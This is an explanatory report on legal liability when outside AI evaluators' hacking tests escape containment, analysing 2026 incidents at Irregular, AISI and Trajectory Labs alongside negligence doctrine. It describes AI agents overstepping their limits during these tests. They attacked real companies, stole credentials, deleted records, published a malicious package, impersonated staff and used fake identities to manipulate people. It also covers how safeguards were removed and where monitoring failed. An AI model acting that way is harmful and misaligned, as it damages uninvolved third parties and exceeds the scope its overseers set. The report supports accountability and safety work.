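# Who is liable when an outside AI evaluator's test damages someone else's systems

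## What do outside AI evaluators do, and what does it mean to be liable?

AI evaluators test AI models to find out what they can do and how safely they behave. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, run many of these tests themselves and bring in outside organisations for others. Some tests measure whether a model can hack, and these should target only practice machines. In 2026, models in several hacking tests reached the open internet and broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. Who must pay for such damage depends on the general law of accidents, the agreement between the company and its tester, and the insurance they hold.

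### The parties to a test

The developer is the company that makes the model, and it usually commissions the test. The evaluator is the outside firm, nonprofit or public body that tests it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) counts Apollo Research, METR and Irregular among the evaluators. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals of their own, METR measures how much substantial work an AI can carry out, and Irregular concentrates on hacking. Governments have also set up evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

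Developers have their own testing teams, but Hurel and colleagues point out that pace and commercial pressure can leave those teams with blind spots. An outside tester brings different methods and has less stake in a favorable result, though the developer is still usually the tester's customer. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result. The contract excerpts in that post cover confidentiality and the evaluator's right to publish, but not damage to third parties.

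An evaluator can be much smaller than its customers. Irregular, which ran tests for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, has roughly 45 employees and has raised about $80 million from investors, according to Frenkel's August 2026 New York Times article, *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* That is little money compared with the damage a serious break-in at a large company could cause, let alone several.

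The outside party is a person or organisation that never agreed to the test and whose systems the test reached. It may not know that the evaluator exists. Any of these parties may have an insurer. The developer's or evaluator's insurer may have to pay claims that others bring against its policyholder, while the outside party's insurer may pay to repair the affected systems.

### How a hacking test works

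Evaluators normally test an AI agent, which Scientific American describes as a model connected to tools and designed to act across many steps on its own. In a hacking test, the main tool is a command line. The model writes a command, and a program around the model runs it on a computer and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next command. This can go on for hundreds of turns. The model may be running on the developer's servers, but its commands take effect on the machine where the program runs them and on anything that machine can reach.

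The usual format is the capture-the-flag challenge, which comes from hacking contests for people. In PicoCTF, the largest such contest for school and college students, entrants break into systems, decrypt files and take malware apart. An Anthropic employee entered the company's model, Claude, in PicoCTF in the spring of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025).

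Irregular's challenges give an AI model a goal, a description of the environment and instructions for the tools. Irregular hides a flag in a file or in a machine's memory. The flag is a string nobody could guess, usually made of random characters. The model gets a limited number of interactions, and it isn't told how to find the flag. The run counts as a success if the flag appears in the model's commands, their output or its answer, so no human has to judge how well the model did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes challenges in which the model is told that the flag is on another machine on the network and that it must break in and retrieve it, using any method.

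The harder tests imitate a whole organisation. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one in which the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company gain access to a production database. The model has to survey the company's assets, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Before a model's release, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more on that model and at least one other for comparison, usually with only 48 to 72 hours available. At that volume, people cannot read everything the agents do. Automatic alarms are less useful than they would be elsewhere, because a hacking test's logs are full of attacks by design.

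Developers commission many of these tests with some of the model's safeguards switched off. Publicly released models come with classifiers, which are filters that monitor inputs and outputs and block requests such as writing malware. If a model fails a hacking test with these filters on, testers can't easily tell whether it lacked the ability or the filter stopped it. Developers want to know whether the model has the ability, since a determined misuser may find a way around the filter. OpenAI (2026) says the purpose is to measure "underlying capability", and its outside cybersecurity testers have tried models both with and without the protections.

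The safeguards removed for a test vary. The Claude models in Anthropic's account ran without classifiers or the usual misuse monitoring but kept their safety training. A "helpful-only" model also lacks safety training and will answer any request, however harmful. Without the safeguards, protecting everyone else depends mostly on containment, the technical and organisational measures that keep a test from affecting anything outside its environment. Anthropic accepts that testing without the safeguards is safe only if the evaluation is "appropriately contained".

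Many tests run without internet access, which makes them safer. But real attackers use the internet, and Irregular argues that some threat scenarios lose their realism without it. AISI has deliberately left the connection open so that agents could download tools. Leaving it open can make a test more informative, but it also adds risk, and some of that risk falls on outsiders who have no say in the decision.

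### Who controls the machines

Whoever controls the machines where the agent acts can normally block its internet access, or at least check that it is blocked. A court would therefore want to know early on who controlled those machines, which varies by testing arrangement.

Often the evaluator runs the test on its own machines and reaches the model through an API, which lets one program use another over a network. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way. OpenAI supplied the finished model and a "railfree" version over the API under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. In such a test the evaluator typically controls the computers and their network. The developer keeps control of the model because it decides which safeguards to remove and can cut the connection. It can also attach conditions. For example, Anthropic's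 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of containment practices.

An evaluator may instead build the environment and leave the developer to run it, alone or with help. A developer that runs it on its own computers controls the machines, but the evaluator has chosen the targets and perhaps the network settings. Anthropic says its partners "create and assist in running" some of its hacking tests, which suggests that building and running are not sharply separated in practice. Anthropic says that in the tests that went wrong, the prompt was its own and the environment was Irregular's, and it attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company says in its account whose staff operated the machines day to day. When two firms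 share a set-up, each may assume that the other has checked the connection.

In the autumn of 2026, developers began hosting evaluators' staff in their own offices. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe a model during training and talk to the people who build it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced this kind of access for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace.

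OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site. The access appears much narrower than the "employee level" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

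Here the developer typically controls the machines, and much of the embedded team's work is inspection. Transluce, for example, will review the tests OpenAI already runs. An embedded team is therefore less likely to leave a connection open itself, though it could still give bad advice about one. When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, it wrote that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". That is a public statement about accountability, not a promise to cover Accenture's costs if a test does damage.

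A government institute usually tests on its own machines, much as a private evaluator does. AISI's *Incident Report* describes runs in the institute's research environment, on virtual machines that separated the agents from its other systems. As a trusted partner, AISI could disable the developers' classifiers, and AISI itself decided to allow internet access. CAISI also evaluates models directly. But if an institute's test damaged a business, the business's claim would be against a public body, and states have their own rules about when people may sue them.

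### What liability means

Someone who is liable for a loss has a legal duty to pay for it. This section uses an invented case to explain the legal terms, which broadly follow the common law of England and the United States, though details vary by country and state.

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $200,000 to test a model, and one of the evaluator's engineers leaves a firewall open. While looking for its flag, the agent reaches the internet and breaks into a furniture retailer's ordering system. The retailer spends $900,000 investigating the break-in and rebuilding the system.

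The retailer has no contract with anyone involved, so it would sue in tort, the part of the law that lets people claim compensation for wrongs that don't depend on a contract. The most likely tort is negligence, which is carelessness for which the law requires compensation. The retailer would have to show that the evaluator owed it a duty to take reasonable care, that the evaluator failed to take it (a competent tester would have checked the firewall), that this failure caused the break-in, and that the break-in caused a kind of loss the law compensates. It could try the same argument against the developer, which supplied the model and removed its safeguards. Any of these steps may fail, but we will assume for now that they all succeed and that the retailer can recover the full $900,000.

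A contract is an agreement that the law will enforce between the people who made it. If the evaluator promised the developer that the test would stay isolated, the evaluator has broken that promise, and the developer can claim for its own losses. The retailer normally cannot sue for breaking the promise, because the evaluator did not make it to the retailer.

The same contract may contain an indemnity, which is a promise by one party to cover specified losses or claims that fall on the other. If the developer has agreed to indemnify the evaluator against outsiders' claims, and the retailer sues the evaluator and wins $900,000, the evaluator can recover that sum from the developer. A small evaluator may also promise to indemnify a large developer.

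A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. Suppose there is no indemnity, the contract caps the evaluator's liability to the developer at the $200,000 fee, and the retailer sues the developer instead. The developer pays the retailer $900,000, then makes a claim against the evaluator for breaking its promise to keep the test isolated. The developer recovers at most $200,000 and loses at least $700,000.

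Liability insurance is a contract in which an insurer takes a premium and agrees to pay claims that other people bring against the insured, up to a limit. Exclusions in the contract remove certain kinds of loss from the cover. If the retailer sues the evaluator, and the evaluator has no indemnity but has a policy that covers the claim up to $500,000, the insurer pays $500,000 and the evaluator must pay the remaining $400,000.

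The retailer's claim is for $900,000 in each version. The indemnity, the cap and the policy affect who ultimately bears the loss, but not whether the retailer has a claim. Under the rule lawyers call privity, a contract creates rights and duties for those who made it and generally cannot impose burdens on anyone else. The evaluator cannot use the $200,000 cap against the retailer, because the retailer never accepted it. A clause in which the developer and evaluator agreed that neither would be liable to anyone else would not bind the retailer either. Unless a statute limits the claim, only the retailer can give it up, for instance by accepting a settlement.

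AI evaluation differs from ordinary security testing in who may be harmed. In a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a client's own systems, the client is the organisation most likely to suffer damage. Because the client signed the contract, a liability cap in it can limit the client's claim. When an evaluator tests a developer's model, the customer is the developer, but the test may damage the systems of a company that isn't party to the contract, such as a furniture retailer.

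The private terms can still matter to the retailer. If it won a $900,000 judgment against an evaluator with $100,000 in the bank, it would probably collect only a small part. Lawyers would call such an evaluator judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay the damages it may cause. An indemnity from a wealthy developer, or an insurance policy that covers the loss, makes the retailer more likely to be paid. But the retailer negotiated neither, and it will probably learn whether they exist only after the break-in.

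## What happened in the tests that reached real systems in 2026?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had run that test itself, without an outside evaluator. The news led Anthropic to search its own records, and by mid-November it was public that agents had acted against third parties in tests by three outside evaluators: Irregular, AISI and Trajectory Labs.

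Robinson (2026), in *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, argues against treating these cases as one repeated accident. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler likewise warned that mixing up the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases would lead companies to fix the wrong things. The differences also affect who might have to pay, because the evaluator did not control the same things in each case.

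### Irregular's environments

Anthropic began its search and stopped all its hacking tests on Thursday, July 23, and had found three incidents by the next day. On Monday, July 27, it told Irregular about the incidents and contacted the three organisations that Claude had broken into. It published an account on July 30. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the three incidents occurred in six of them.

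In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which shared its name with the fictional company in the test. Irregular normally checks that an invented company name doesn't belong to a real business or website, but its engineers missed this one because the domain was not widely known. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real one on the internet and attacked that instead. It took credentials (passwords and similar keys) and got into a database that held several hundred rows of the company's live data. In every run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued the attack. In a longer assessment that September, Anthropic (2026) added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

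Claude Mythos 5 harmed a company it was not targeting. It published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, to get it installed on the fictional company's systems. The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages on isolated machines to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner exposed its credentials when it ran the package, and Claude used them to get into the vendor's live database.

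An unreleased research model lost its target partway through its task because the environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for a replacement, scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's web application by well-known methods. It stopped once its reasoning identified the company as real. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic repeatedly restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the attempts.

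Anthropic's first search had missed a batch of transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR's planned review of the incidents, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, running in a test that the same partner had built, had broken into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The seven runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an agent could work for more than a day without anyone at either company noticing that it had left the test.

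The two organisations Anthropic reached in July had not detected the break-ins either. The earliest incidents in that group dated from April. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation when it published, but by September it had notified everyone affected. The victims of the January incident waited at least six months to be notified.

On August 4, OpenAI also acknowledged that AISI and Irregular had recently reported incidents with its models, according to CyberScoop. The Record reported that in Irregular's test, an OpenAI model had compromised a website that shared a name with the target. That fits Irregular's finding that models from a few of its customers were involved in the name mix-up. Meta confirmed the same week that Irregular had been involved in an incident with one of its tests.

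Irregular waited for all the relevant customers to comment before publishing its own report. It says fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations reached real systems, while Anthropic's July figures imply a rate of about 1 in 23,500 runs. An insurer would want rates like these to set a premium, but the two figures don't cover the same set of tests.

The companies also count the incidents differently. Irregular wrote that all the disclosures after July 30 concerned "the same underlying issue", which came from a single test scenario. That description fits the mix-up over a company's name, but not everything Anthropic disclosed, because each of the three July incidents had a different scenario and a different route to the internet. Opus 4.7 had a direct connection, Mythos 5 found login details inside the exercise that opened a route, and the research model went through the target machines.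 Irregular may have meant only the name mix-up, since its account mainly covers that. The count could matter to an insurer, because some policies treat claims with a common cause as one claim.

### Why was the connection open?

In its July account, Anthropic blamed both a misunderstanding with Irregular and a "misconfiguration". A misunderstanding would mean that Anthropic thought the environment was sealed while Irregular thought it was supposed to be open, whereas a misconfiguration would mean that they had agreed to seal it and somebody got a setting wrong. OpenAI, quoted in The Record, described "a testing-environment misconfiguration" by Irregular, which puts the mistake on the evaluator.

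Irregular wrote that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but did not say who made it available. It also defended internet access as a way to make tests realistic, and promised a clearer process for agreeing with customers on how each test is set up. This could mean that Irregular wanted the connection for realism and Anthropic never learned of it, which would explain why Anthropic told Claude in its prompt that it had no internet access.

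But the two companies' statements don't support this. Anthropic wrote that neither company knew of the misconfiguration until the July review, and Irregular's use of the word "unintentionally" is consistent with that. Perhaps Irregular built some environments with internet access and some without, the companies never clearly agreed which were which, and nobody tested the connection before the runs began. A written specification for each test would show whether this guess is right, but neither company quotes one.

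How much each firm pays could depend heavily on whether Irregular agreed to seal the test environment. If it agreed and then set the environment up wrongly, Anthropic can argue that it relied on a specialist. If it never agreed, Anthropic shares the fault, particularly because its own prompt contained the false statement about internet access. Either way, both firms had chances to catch the problem. Anthropic concedes that checking every internet path beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped, and that both firms could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly. It also wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That statement is hard to read as an acceptance of legal liability, because Anthropic presented it as part of a blameless review, an engineering practice that avoids looking for a culprit.

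Anthropic changed its mind about how far the models were at fault for using the open connection. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its makers intend. It had believed the models when they described the real systems as part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

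In Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5, researchers took the outputs the model had received during the PyPI incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. When the researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but was about as likely to go ahead. It gave up its original way of publishing the package only when they inserted a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

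The experiments also suggest that stating the scope clearly might not be enough. None of the four prompts had told Claude which systems were in scope, and in July Anthropic thought it likely that a clear statement would have kept Claude off the internet. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 of the scope immediately before its next action, it stopped 90% of the time, but when the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. They added these reminders after the model had already gone astray, so an instruction at the start might work better. But the PyPI run lasted almost 1,900 actions, and the effect of one instruction might not last that long.

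Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. So an outsider's lawyer could point to both Irregular's environment and Anthropic's model. Oddly, Irregular plays down the model's role. It says the company with the shared name had such weak security that most leading models could easily have broken in, and that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model.

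### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI's trouble began with an internet connection it had deliberately left open. In late July 2026, it ran seven models in 122 runs to compare a new practice network with an existing one. The agents began acting against outsiders on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

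AISI reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in a single run. Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is far higher than Irregular's, but AISI counted attempts, most of which failed, and it deliberately gave its agents open access.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project that the public uses. It researched the people who maintain the project, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent people messages and files to try to get them to run harmful code. One member of the public grew suspicious and opened some of it in a secure, isolated environment. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on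 the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

AISI criticized its own role in what happened. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It relied on general security monitoring that was not designed to follow a test as it ran. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going outside the limits as the only way to solve the task, although agents in some other runs misbehaved with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because the need for that instruction had not been clear with earlier models.

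A claimant could rely heavily on these admissions, since AISI chose the setting that let the agents out and knew the choice carried some risk. AISI would probably answer that it did what other testers did. It describes open internet access and disabled classifiers as common practice in frontier AI evaluation at the time.

Most of this took place on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. AISI notified GitHub before publishing on August 4, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users it had contacted. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) treated the model's alignment and AISI's own security as contributing causes, much as Anthropic had in September. AISI also repeated that the incident had caused no real-world harm.

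### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

In the October case, Trajectory Labs was running an alignment evaluation, which examines how a model behaves rather than how well it can hack. The outside party was Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Both organisations published reports on November 13.

According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), Trajectory gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch's live website for benchmark answers, but it had none. They probed for hidden parts of the site, tried to attack its database and impersonated Epoch's staff by name and job title. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice went back to the real one.

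Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports three events in October and says the agents accessed no private data. Neely describes a gap in oversight at Trajectory after a manager went on medical leave. This failure is more ordinary than a novel software flaw or a model misreading its surroundings, and it could happen at any small firm.

The timing of the local copy could matter a great deal. If Trajectory set it up because it had seen the agents attacking Epoch's site, it knew about the danger before they returned to the site. Trajectory would then have a harder time than Irregular explaining why the next attack was possible, because Irregular can argue that it didn't know the connection was open. If the copy was part of the original design, Trajectory may have had no such warning.

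### Who controlled what

For Irregular, the table covers Anthropic's runs, on which the two companies have published the most detail.

| | Irregular's environments | AISI's test | Trajectory Labs' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed the scenario | Irregular | AISI | Trajectory Labs |
| Ran the machines | Irregular supplied the environment; day-to-day operation is unclear | AISI | Apparently Trajectory Labs |
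| Wrote the prompt | Anthropic, with target details from the scenario | AISI | Trajectory Labs |
| Removed safeguards | Anthropic | AISI, as the developers allowed | Unclear |
| Could watch the logs | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI | Trajectory Labs, with a gap in oversight |
| Found the problem | Anthropic | AISI's security team | Unclear |
| Told the victims | Anthropic; Irregular says it also made sure of this | AISI, working with GitHub | Unclear |

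AISI did nearly everything itself, so anyone harmed by the agents would naturally pursue AISI first, rather than Anthropic or OpenAI. In Trajectory's case, Neely does not name the models' developer or say who commissioned the test, so it is hard to tell whether there is a second company to pursue.

Responsibility is most divided in the Irregular case, where the hardest part is telling who controlled the machines. Irregular says the simulated target's addresses were "within our network", and in the research model's incident, Claude reached the internet through its target machines. This suggests that Irregular controlled at least some of the machines with an open internet connection. Anthropic says the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure separate from its sensitive systems, but does not say whose infrastructure it was.

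Anthropic's part is clearer on safeguards. Anthropic says the protections on its publicly available models would have blocked what Claude did, and it chose to run the tests without them. Both companies could read the logs, but Anthropic found the break-ins only when it reviewed old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure, so without that disclosure the victims might still not know.

The work was divided differently for different customers. Irregular found in its own investigation that several developers' models had attacked the company with the shared name, and OpenAI credits Irregular with reporting the incident involving OpenAI's model. A developer that learned of a break-in from its evaluator is in a different position from one that had the evidence in its own files for months. It would be useful to know whether OpenAI had the relevant logs and, if so, for how long.

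### Losses and claims

Anthropic, Irregular and AISI put no money figure on the damage in their accounts. The company with the shared name probably suffered most, since it had to deal with stolen credentials, copied user data and deleted records. If the data was personal, it may also have had to inform its customers and a regulator. The security vendor whose database Claude entered would have needed to replace its credentials and check what Claude had seen. The other systems that ran the package probably suffered little, because their owners' business is running suspicious software on isolated machines. The 9,000 scanned targets probably had few costs, because a scan on its own rarely costs anything and Anthropic reports a break-in at only one company in that incident.

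AISI found no real-world harm, although it says some of the agents' actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. A software maintainer spent time fending off an agent's fake identities, GitHub's staff spent time cleaning up, and Epoch's staff had to investigate. The lost time is a real loss, but it would be small compared with the cost of a break-in, and a lawyer might advise against suing over it.

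Anthropic wrote in July that it was working with the two organisations it had reached "to remediate", and Irregular wrote that it was continuing "to address any impact". Either phrase could mean technical help, money or both. Neither company's account of the incidents mentions compensation, a legal claim or insurance, nor does AISI's August report. Victims may still have received money, since companies usually keep settlements confidential. A victim that learned of a break-in only in the summer of 2026 could easily still be deciding what to do in December.

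A victim that wanted to sue would need evidence, and the companies it would be suing hold most of it. Anthropic has published a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI run but withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. Irregular wants companies to share transcripts only under a framework they have set up in advance. METR has wide access to Anthropic's transcripts, and Anthropic's staff may give it confidential information, under an initial eight-week agreement that the parties can extend. METR's findings could give victims an account from someone other than the two firms that might be liable.

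## Can the damaged organisation sue, and whom?

An organisation that suffers damage from an escaped test can sue the evaluator, the developer or both. Its most natural claim is negligence, though it would probably find it easier to prove carelessness than to show that negligence law covers its kind of loss. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim, so lawyers have to argue from older cases about gas leaks, mass emails and severed power cables. California law is likely to matter most, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there, but other states' rules can differ.

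### The lawsuits so far

The organisations that AI agents broke into have not brought any of the best-known lawsuits. On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST wants an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it), not damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said LASST sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was taking no action.

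California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, arguing that it misled the public and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits, the return of any money OpenAI obtained improperly, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. None of these remedies is designed to reimburse Hugging Face for its clean-up. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on November 12, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they want to halt development of the most advanced models.

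These cases could still help victims by bringing out evidence. Bonta alleges, for example, that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A victim that filed its own suit could demand documents directly. Robinson (2026) notes that a company may have to preserve its agents' logs once it can reasonably anticipate litigation, and that a federal court can take measures against a company that loses them.

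### Did anyone fail to take reasonable care?

Lawyers interviewed for the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expected most civil suits to depend on negligence. A negligence claim first requires a duty of care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* summarises the California Civil Code as making everyone responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of ordinary care. Courts make exceptions only for strong policy reasons. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the California Supreme Court listed the factors to weigh, which include how foreseeable the harm was, how heavy a burden the duty would impose, and whether insurance is available at a reasonable cost. A company that runs a hacking agent has created the danger itself, so a court would probably find that it had a duty to avoid damaging other people's property.

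Breach is the second element. Robinson finds no settled legal standard of care for AI evaluations, although restricting network access and monitoring continuously are recognised ways to manage the risk. Without one, a court would ask what a reasonable tester would have done. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss.

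Suppose 1 in 20,000 of Irregular's simulations reached a real system, a rate consistent with its own figure, and each incident cost the victim $900,000, as the furniture retailer's did. The expected loss would be $45 per simulation, or $225,000 for a batch of 5,000. An engineer could probably check the batch's internet connection in an afternoon. Most incidents would cost much less than $900,000, but the check would be worthwhile even if the expected loss were a hundredth as large.

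Live monitoring is harder to judge this way, because ordinary alarms work poorly in hacking tests and useful monitoring could require new software and many more staff. A claimant would do better to focus on the unchecked connection, and could also point to the company name that Irregular's check missed. Irregular now thinks evaluators should repeat such checks before each run, because new websites keep appearing.

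An evaluator may answer, as AISI did, that it followed common practice. That would help in court but would not be a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners had fitted radios, but the court still found the owner at fault, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

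The companies' own reports could also become evidence. American courts generally don't let a claimant prove negligence by showing that the defendant fixed the problem afterwards, a rule meant to encourage repairs. But the rule usually doesn't exclude statements about what went wrong, so a claimant could probably quote Anthropic's concession that checking every internet path beforehand would have helped.

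### Can the defendant blame the model?

The claimant must then show that the carelessness caused the damage. This is easy to show factually in the Irregular cases, because Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened in properly isolated environments. But the damage must also be a reasonably foreseeable result of the carelessness, which is harder to show. A third party's deliberate crime can break the causal chain if nobody could have expected it, and a defendant might argue that the model is such a third party.

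American law gives this argument little support. Courts often follow the Restatements, which are summaries of the common law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its 2006 Restatement on agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when the program malfunctions in a way nobody expected. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) instead tries analysing AI agents through the relationship between a principal and the agent who acts on the principal's behalf. This may help assign responsibility among companies, but a model cannot own money or pay a judgment, so a claimant still needs a human or corporate defendant.

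California has gone further with AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026. The statute covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. This would normally include both developers and evaluators. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The statute's definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, does not depend on whether the system is sold, so it should cover an unreleased model.

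AB 316 removes a defence but doesn't create a claim. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". A defendant can still contest causation and foreseeability, or blame another person or company. An evaluator could not argue that the model acted by itself, but could argue that no competent tester would have expected a model to do what it did. A judge will have to distinguish between these two very similar arguments. LASST relies on AB 316 in its suit against OpenAI, so that court may be among the first to do so. But LASST describes its own harm as dozens of hours of diverted staff work, and OpenAI could reply that its agents did not cause that harm in the sense the statute means.

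Testers also have a weaker claim to surprise than they did at the start of the year. In January 2026, a tester could plausibly say it had never heard of an agent leaving a test and attacking a third party. By October, when Trajectory Labs' agents probed Epoch AI's website, the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents had been public for months. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* warns that jurors may treat even unexpected AI conduct as a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* expects companies to face higher standards as people come to see such attacks as foreseeable. OpenAI could find it hard to plead surprise even over its July incident. LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents had reached the internet by May 26 and took over an internal software tool on June 26. It also alleges that OpenAI took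 the tool offline on July 5 but restarted the tests two days later.

### What if the victim lost only money?

Negligence law treats purely financial losses much less generously than injuries or property damage. Under the economic loss rule, a claimant usually cannot recover such losses from a careless stranger. The rule reflects a worry that one accident can affect the finances of an almost unlimited number of people.

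California's leading recent decision arose from a gas leak that began in 2015 at the Aliso Canyon storage facility near Los Angeles. The leak drove thousands of residents out of the area for months, and local businesses that lost customers sued the gas company. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage.

The court left room for cases in which the parties have a special relationship. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a contractor took too long to renovate part of an airport building, knowing that a delay would hurt a restaurant there, and the restaurant lost business. The restaurant could sue even though it had no contract with the contractor. The victim of an escaped test will rarely have such a relationship with the evaluator, since the evaluator may never have heard of the victim.

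The victim therefore needs to show property damage. If it does, it can normally also recover the financial losses that result. The computers themselves usually still work after a break-in, so the claim will usually depend on whether damage to data counts as property damage. In the furniture retailer's case, the whole $900,000 could depend on this.

The victim's argument is weakest when data was copied, because the owner still has the original. After hackers stole card details from the retailer TJX, the banks that issued the cards argued that they had lost property because the details were now worthless. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2009, reasoning that the loss did not result from physical destruction.

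A victim has a better argument if its data was deleted or altered. New York's highest court decided in 2007 that electronic records can be the subject of conversion, the tort of treating another person's property as one's own. But a California appeals court decided in 2003 that a business whose database had crashed had suffered no "direct physical loss" under its insurance policy. Neither decision settles the question for negligence, but they suggest that the company with the shared name, some of whose records Claude Opus 4.7 deleted, has a stronger claim than an organisation whose data Claude only read. The company that Meta's model broke into may also have a good claim. Robinson mentions a press report, which Meta has not confirmed, that the model altered the company's internal systems.

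Some states apply the rule less strictly. In 2018, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court allowed employees of the hospital group UPMC to sue it for purely financial losses after hackers stole their personal data. The court held that UPMC owed them a duty independent of any contract because it had collected the data and stored it insecurely. An evaluator has also created a danger, although it hasn't collected its victim's data. A damaged organisation might therefore have a claim in Pennsylvania that it would lack in California.

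### Trespass without a person at the keyboard

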